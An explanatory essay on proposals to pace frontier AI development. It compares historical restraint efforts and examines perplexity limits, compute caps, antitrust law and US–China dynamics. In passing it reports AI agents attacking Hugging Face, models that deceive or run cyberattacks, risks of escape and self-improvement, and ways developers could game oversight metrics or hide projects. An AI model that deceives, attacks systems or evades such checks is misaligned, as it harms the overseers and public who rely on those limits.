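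Limits on nuclear weapons came late and covered mainly what each side could check. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because they couldn't agree on inspections. The first treaties limiting missiles followed in 1972, when each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. The world has about 12,000 nuclear weapons today, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

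Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading did better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Maas notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 weapons programmes they started or considered. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many countries did acquire these weapons despite the limits, as Barnett and colleagues emphasise, but many more could have and didn't. Some, such as South Korea, relied on American protection and gave in to American pressure. That worked because a superpower that already had the weapons was restraining others, which would be a poor model for restraining the superpower itself.

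A ban on a dangerous technology can fail when nobody can check whether countries are complying. More than 100 countries eventually joined a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Gain forgone | Who had to agree | Could others see cheating? | Did a disaster come first? | Did restraint last? |
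|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Months of research | Scientists and their funders | Partly | No | The pause lasted seven months, the rules much longer |
| Human cloning | Small, and slow to arrive | Individual countries, without a universal treaty | Often only after a birth | No | Yes, so far |
| CFCs | A profitable market, until substitutes arrived | A few large producers, then nearly every country | Yes, in the atmosphere | Measured damage, but no sudden disaster | Yes |
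| GM crops | Cheaper farming | Each country alone | Yes, by testing seed | No, though a different food scandal helped | In much of Europe, but not worldwide |
| Nuclear weapons | Enormous military power | Two superpowers for arms cuts, most countries for non-proliferation | Large tests and missiles, but not every programme | Two destroyed cities, then a near-disaster | Partly |

Five cases chosen for their fame can't establish a general rule, but the size of the gain clearly matters. Restraint came quickly where little was at stake, and countries raced hardest to build the most valuable technology on the list. The determinists are right about this, but they are less convincing when they conclude that competition makes restraint impossible where the gain is large, because even nuclear rivals accepted limits once they could see enough of what the other was doing.

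### Do rules have to wait for a disaster?

The British think tank Chatham House argues that international regimes have "rarely emerged from foresight alone", and that progress on AI may have to wait until the consequences of inaction become too serious. It cites the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis. Chernobyl certainly sped up international cooperation on nuclear accidents. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to warn one another of such accidents.

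But there are counterexamples. The Asilomar scientists acted on a danger nobody had yet seen. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used widely. These agreements required their members to give up little, so they don't prove that foresight could overcome a large commercial interest. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence. Governments had signed a framework treaty on ozone in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. That discovery was alarming and surely helped the later negotiations, but the damage it revealed was to the ozone layer, and the worst harm to people still lay ahead.

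A near miss can also be enough to prompt restrictions, as the Cuban missile crisis was for the test ban. The Hugging Face break-in may be the closest equivalent in AI so far. The White House Accord came about two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, although a voluntary accord is a much weaker response than a treaty.

A disaster doesn't guarantee good rules. Korzekwa thinks Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. Italy voted against nuclear power the year after the accident and soon closed its plants. Chatham House warns that what follows a crisis depends heavily on earlier preparation. Diplomats negotiated the Chernobyl convention quickly, for example, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985.

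### Which of these conditions AI meets

AI does well on the number of actors, since a workable agreement would need fewer parties at the start than the Montreal Protocol had.

Cheating would be partly visible because advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain and large data centres are hard to hide. But Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI model can look much like one updating a search engine. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they don't show what a chip is computing. Developers also need less and less compute to reach a given capability.

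The large gains people expect from AI are the biggest obstacle to restraining it. Maas observes that restraint was easier in the past when a technology needed long and uncertain development and earned nothing in the meantime. AI already brings its developers large revenues, and both Washington and Beijing expect it to bring military power. In that respect it is much closer to nuclear weapons than to cloning. Grace replies that a machine likely to kill its makers is not worth having, but this argument encourages restraint only if the people building the machine believe it is likely to kill them.

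How much developers would have to give up also depends on what they are asked to do. If they all slowed together, they could keep selling their current models and would lose mainly the extra profit from having better ones sooner. Such a slowdown would be more like the recombinant DNA pause than a ban on cloning, though the biologists paused before an industry existed to object.

Permanent restraint would also have to work much better for AI than it did for earlier technologies. Korzekwa notes that the danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so a rule that prevents half of them removes about half the danger. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, an agreement as successful as nuclear non-proliferation, which left nine countries with nuclear weapons, would still fail. An agreement to delay AI would only have to hold until developers know how to build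 such a system safely, although nobody can say how long that would take.

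## Could companies and countries agree on a slower pace?

By late 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic supported pacing, or limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed his support after the Hugging Face break-in. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare for each new level of capability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

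Supporting a slower pace is much easier than designing an agreement to achieve it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice, and warns that if nobody works out good mechanisms now, politicians will turn to a bad one later. An agreement has to settle what it limits, how to measure it, who checks, and what happens to those who break it.

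### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. Each frontier developer would let embedded evaluators confirm that it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Companies would keep training models but would have to take enough time to make them safe.

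Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that period couldn't deceive anyone in a significant way or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little about these dangers by studying them. Today's models sometimes do these things, and he believes one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the risk. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

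In November Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Governments would learn more about what companies are doing from the first three, which might also stop an unsafe release. But a developer could comply with all three and still go as fast as it liked between tests, so most of the slowdown would have to come from the speed limit and the pacing rule. He still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

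### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

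Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They do suggest a way to measure progress, which they take from OpenAI's chief scientist, who had recommended it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

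The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The model learns to predict text in the first stage of training, called pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Suppose a passage continues with three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 just before each one appears. Multiplied together, these make 1/64, and the cube root is 1/4. The model was therefore as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so its perplexity is 4. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

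Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one. According to KIberblick's German report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures it on its own internal source code. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns are calculated from them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is normal.

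| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 2.0 | about 50% |

These small differences add up with every token. Over 100 tokens, the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics would typically give the actual text about three million times the probability GPT-4 gives it.

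Pachocki argues that AI's capabilities come mostly from better prediction, and that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that better prediction produces. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

### What perplexity misses

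Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) doubts that loss would work well as a limit. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. It would also be easy to game and would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

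OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in those years.

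A developer could also make a capable model look weak. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a company that trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model gives a probability of zero to any word containing a Z, so a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but others are subtler. A company may also distort the score innocently, for example by training a model to predict several tokens at a time or by splitting text into tokens differently, both of which it might have good reasons to do.

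Larsen and his co-authors, from the AI Futures Project, also worry about "overhang". While the limit holds, researchers keep discovering better training methods that they aren't allowed to use. If a company then breaks the agreement, or somebody steals the methods, capabilities could jump to nearly where they would have been without the limit.

The three still think the limit would do more good than harm, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. Such a body could fairly easily build a shared set of test documents, so that companies no longer each measured perplexity on their own data. But they also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. If so, a perplexity limit couldn't by itself prevent recursive self-improvement, which is the danger that both OpenAI and Anthropic are most anxious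 to control. (Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity leaves out advances beyond pretraining, and never proposed to use it alone.)

### Limiting research instead

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that a developer uses to make AI more capable. Companies would regularly disclose what they use their chips for, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's example, a developer cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. This makes the slowdown easier to accept than a shutdown, because the developer can still earn money from its chips instead of leaving them idle.

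Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Gan's model of three racing developers implies a shorter delay. If all three cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 15%, the takeoff would last about 25 months instead of 18. Larsen and Dean think even a year probably wouldn't be enough, so they argue that governments should use it to negotiate something more durable.

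Their proposal avoids some of the weakness of limits on single training runs, which become less effective as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, often far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report. California's SB 53 and President Biden's 2023 order both used 10^26 as their threshold, so a ban on anything larger might hardly have slowed Anthropic, although SB 53 also counts later rounds of training, which may put some models over the threshold. A cap on research compute is more robust, because researchers need a lot of compute to discover more efficient methods. But it also becomes less effective if AI systems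 get better at choosing which experiments to run.

### A long delay or a ban

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a more ambitious scenario, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Governments can see what everyone is doing and enforce limits. The team calls the resulting balance "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A country that broke the deal would presumably risk losing its data centres.

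Gan's model gives some support to open research, because developers that immediately share their findings have no lead to race for. Publication would also help anyone outside the deal who had enough chips, so open research depends on controlling the chips well. The team recommends the plan but doesn't expect governments to adopt it, and even in the scenario governments do so "only in the nick of time".

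Others want governments to prohibit superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to act immediately rather than wait for another warning shot. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support for building it.

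A ban has an advantage over pacing because nobody has to work out what speed is safe. It would also let people keep using the AI they already have. But nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce superintelligence, so inspectors would have to enforce a limit on something they can observe, such as compute or automated research. The ban would then have the same gaps as other limits, unless governments set the limit well below the point of danger. A limit that low would give up more of the benefits, such as new medicines, which is a large part of why Amodei opposes stopping. Altman and Brockman accept the principle behind a ban in one case, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

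### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The US Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat the worst kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", which means a company can't defend the agreement by showing that it did some good. According to the legal publication Lawfare, a coordinated pause would fall into this category if a court regarded it as an agreement to restrict output. Companies could then owe three times the damage they caused, and executives could in principle go to prison.

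Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told and would pause work on similar models, and everyone would resume once the danger was under control. According to Lawfare, the antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to pausing.

Courts judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition. This may not help much, because the Supreme Court has refused to accept safety as an excuse for avoiding competition altogether. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court replied that this was an argument against competition itself, which only Congress could accept.

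Developers already cooperate in ways that restrict output less than an agreed slowdown would. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have an arrangement for sharing information. But uncertainty about the law can deter companies even from legal cooperation. US agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, the same year Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allowed.

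*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* recommends that Congress create legal protection for safety cooperation, modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing, and that regulators issue guidance. Since 1984, US law has required courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government don't face triple damages. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, as it did for medical suppliers early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

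Competition law gives developers a good reason not to set a joint speed limit in private, but it doesn't justify having no limit at all. Congress can still impose one, and competition law generally protects companies that lobby together for such a law. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, and a willing government could remove much of that obstacle with a letter.

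### Catching a cheat

What inspectors would look for depends on the kind of limit.

| Limit | Who could check it | An obvious way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Auditors with a shared set of test documents | Improving models through reinforcement learning |
| Share of compute spent on capability research | Auditors with access to the company's records and data centres | Describing the research as safety work or customer service |
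| A US–China deal with open research | Other governments and developers | Running a secret project |
| A ban on superintelligence | National or international inspectors | Staying just below whatever line stands for superintelligence |

Inside a company, embedded evaluators could catch much of this if they had enough access. Catching it between countries is harder. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Anthropic said the leading developers would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down, but it gave few details.

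Under the missile treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let inspectors live outside each other's missile factories for 13 years, despite four decades of distrust. That is an encouraging precedent, but the treaty was hard to enforce because the main penalty for cheating was that the other side would stop complying too. The United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. A private pacing agreement would have much the same weakness, since honest developers could respond to a cheat only by racing again, whereas a government can fine a company or cut off its chips.

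A secret project would need chips that nobody had counted. Even a small one could matter, because in Gan's model speed grows only with the square root of research compute. A secret project with 1% of a big developer's compute would move at a tenth of the speed of a project that used all of it. If capability research were capped at 15% of compute, honest developers would be almost four times as fast as the secret project. But the strictest rule in Gan's calculations allows only 0.06%, and the secret project would then be four times as fast as the honest developers. Mild pacing can therefore work despite some undetected cheating, but a near-halt needs very good inspectors. This comparison assumes that everyone starts with equally good models and methods, so a secret project that had to begin from older models would be less of a threat.

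### What governments have agreed so far

The White House announced steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China in September 2026, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit. A hotline doesn't slow anyone down, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed a ban on most nuclear tests two months after setting up theirs in June 1963. The United States and China have also already agreed on one narrow limit for AI. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

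Chinese officials seem to take the danger more seriously than many Americans assume. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. An essay isn't a negotiating position, and China would have good reasons to want a slowdown while it is behind. Still, the essay makes it harder to assume that Beijing would refuse to talk.

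On 23 November, Al Jazeera reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The UN can bring nearly every government together, but it can't make the United States or China accept a limit, and Trump had already ruled one out.

Smaller groups can agree faster, but often on less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to TNW. The two most important governments, the United States and China, didn't sign, and neither did two of the leading developers, Google and Meta, so the Paris Call could hardly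 have set a common pace even if it had included one.

Shengjia Zhao of Meta wrote in a comment on the employees' statement Pacing the Frontier that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse. Meta's absence from Paris shows that a scientist can support pacing without his company committing to it.

### Would pacing entrench the leaders?

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is sincere but shouldn't be the one to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking it public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can restrain a company without government power behind them. He argues that evaluators who earn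 much less than the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for engineering jobs themselves, and that they won't be independent if Anthropic's backers match the engineers' pay.

This is a strong argument against letting companies write and enforce their own limits, but a weaker one against pacing itself, because a government could set the limit, pay the inspectors and punish violations. Amodei has since proposed legislation, though a company that drafts a law it will have to obey still deserves suspicion.

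The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a related accusation from the right, calling Amodei's fears a convenient way to crush his competition in its headline. But according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to pass stricter ones in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A market leader that only wanted to protect its position would be more likely to ask for the opposite. Still, the design of the limit probably matters more than anyone's motives. If every developer may spend at most 15% of its compute on capability research, the company with the most chips keeps its advantage. A limit on capability itself would make the leader stop first and let the others catch up, so small companies would have the least to fear, but the leader would have less reason to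 agree.

### Losing to China

A limit that lets rival American companies catch up may let Chinese ones catch up too, and this fear has driven much of Washington's resistance to slowing down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought argues that the fear is exaggerated because America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the research, compute increasingly substitutes for scientists, so a country with far more chips could slow down for a while and still recover.

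The advantage is smaller than it sounds if China pools its chips and American companies don't, an objection Parrack considers. If four American developers split their country's compute equally, each would have only a little over twice as much as a single Chinese project. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to work. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei combines his call for pacing with support for three bills to strengthen those controls.

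An American slowdown would probably slow China as well. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese developers partly rely on American progress, because they train their models on answers from American ones and could steal American models and methods. If American models were less capable, there would be less to copy. This weakens the common assumption that China gains a month for every month America waits, though the effect on China would be small once its developers had caught up and no longer needed to copy.

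How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown has to last. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. Under this plan, if China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Washington could slow down for a few months without Beijing's agreement and test how China responded.
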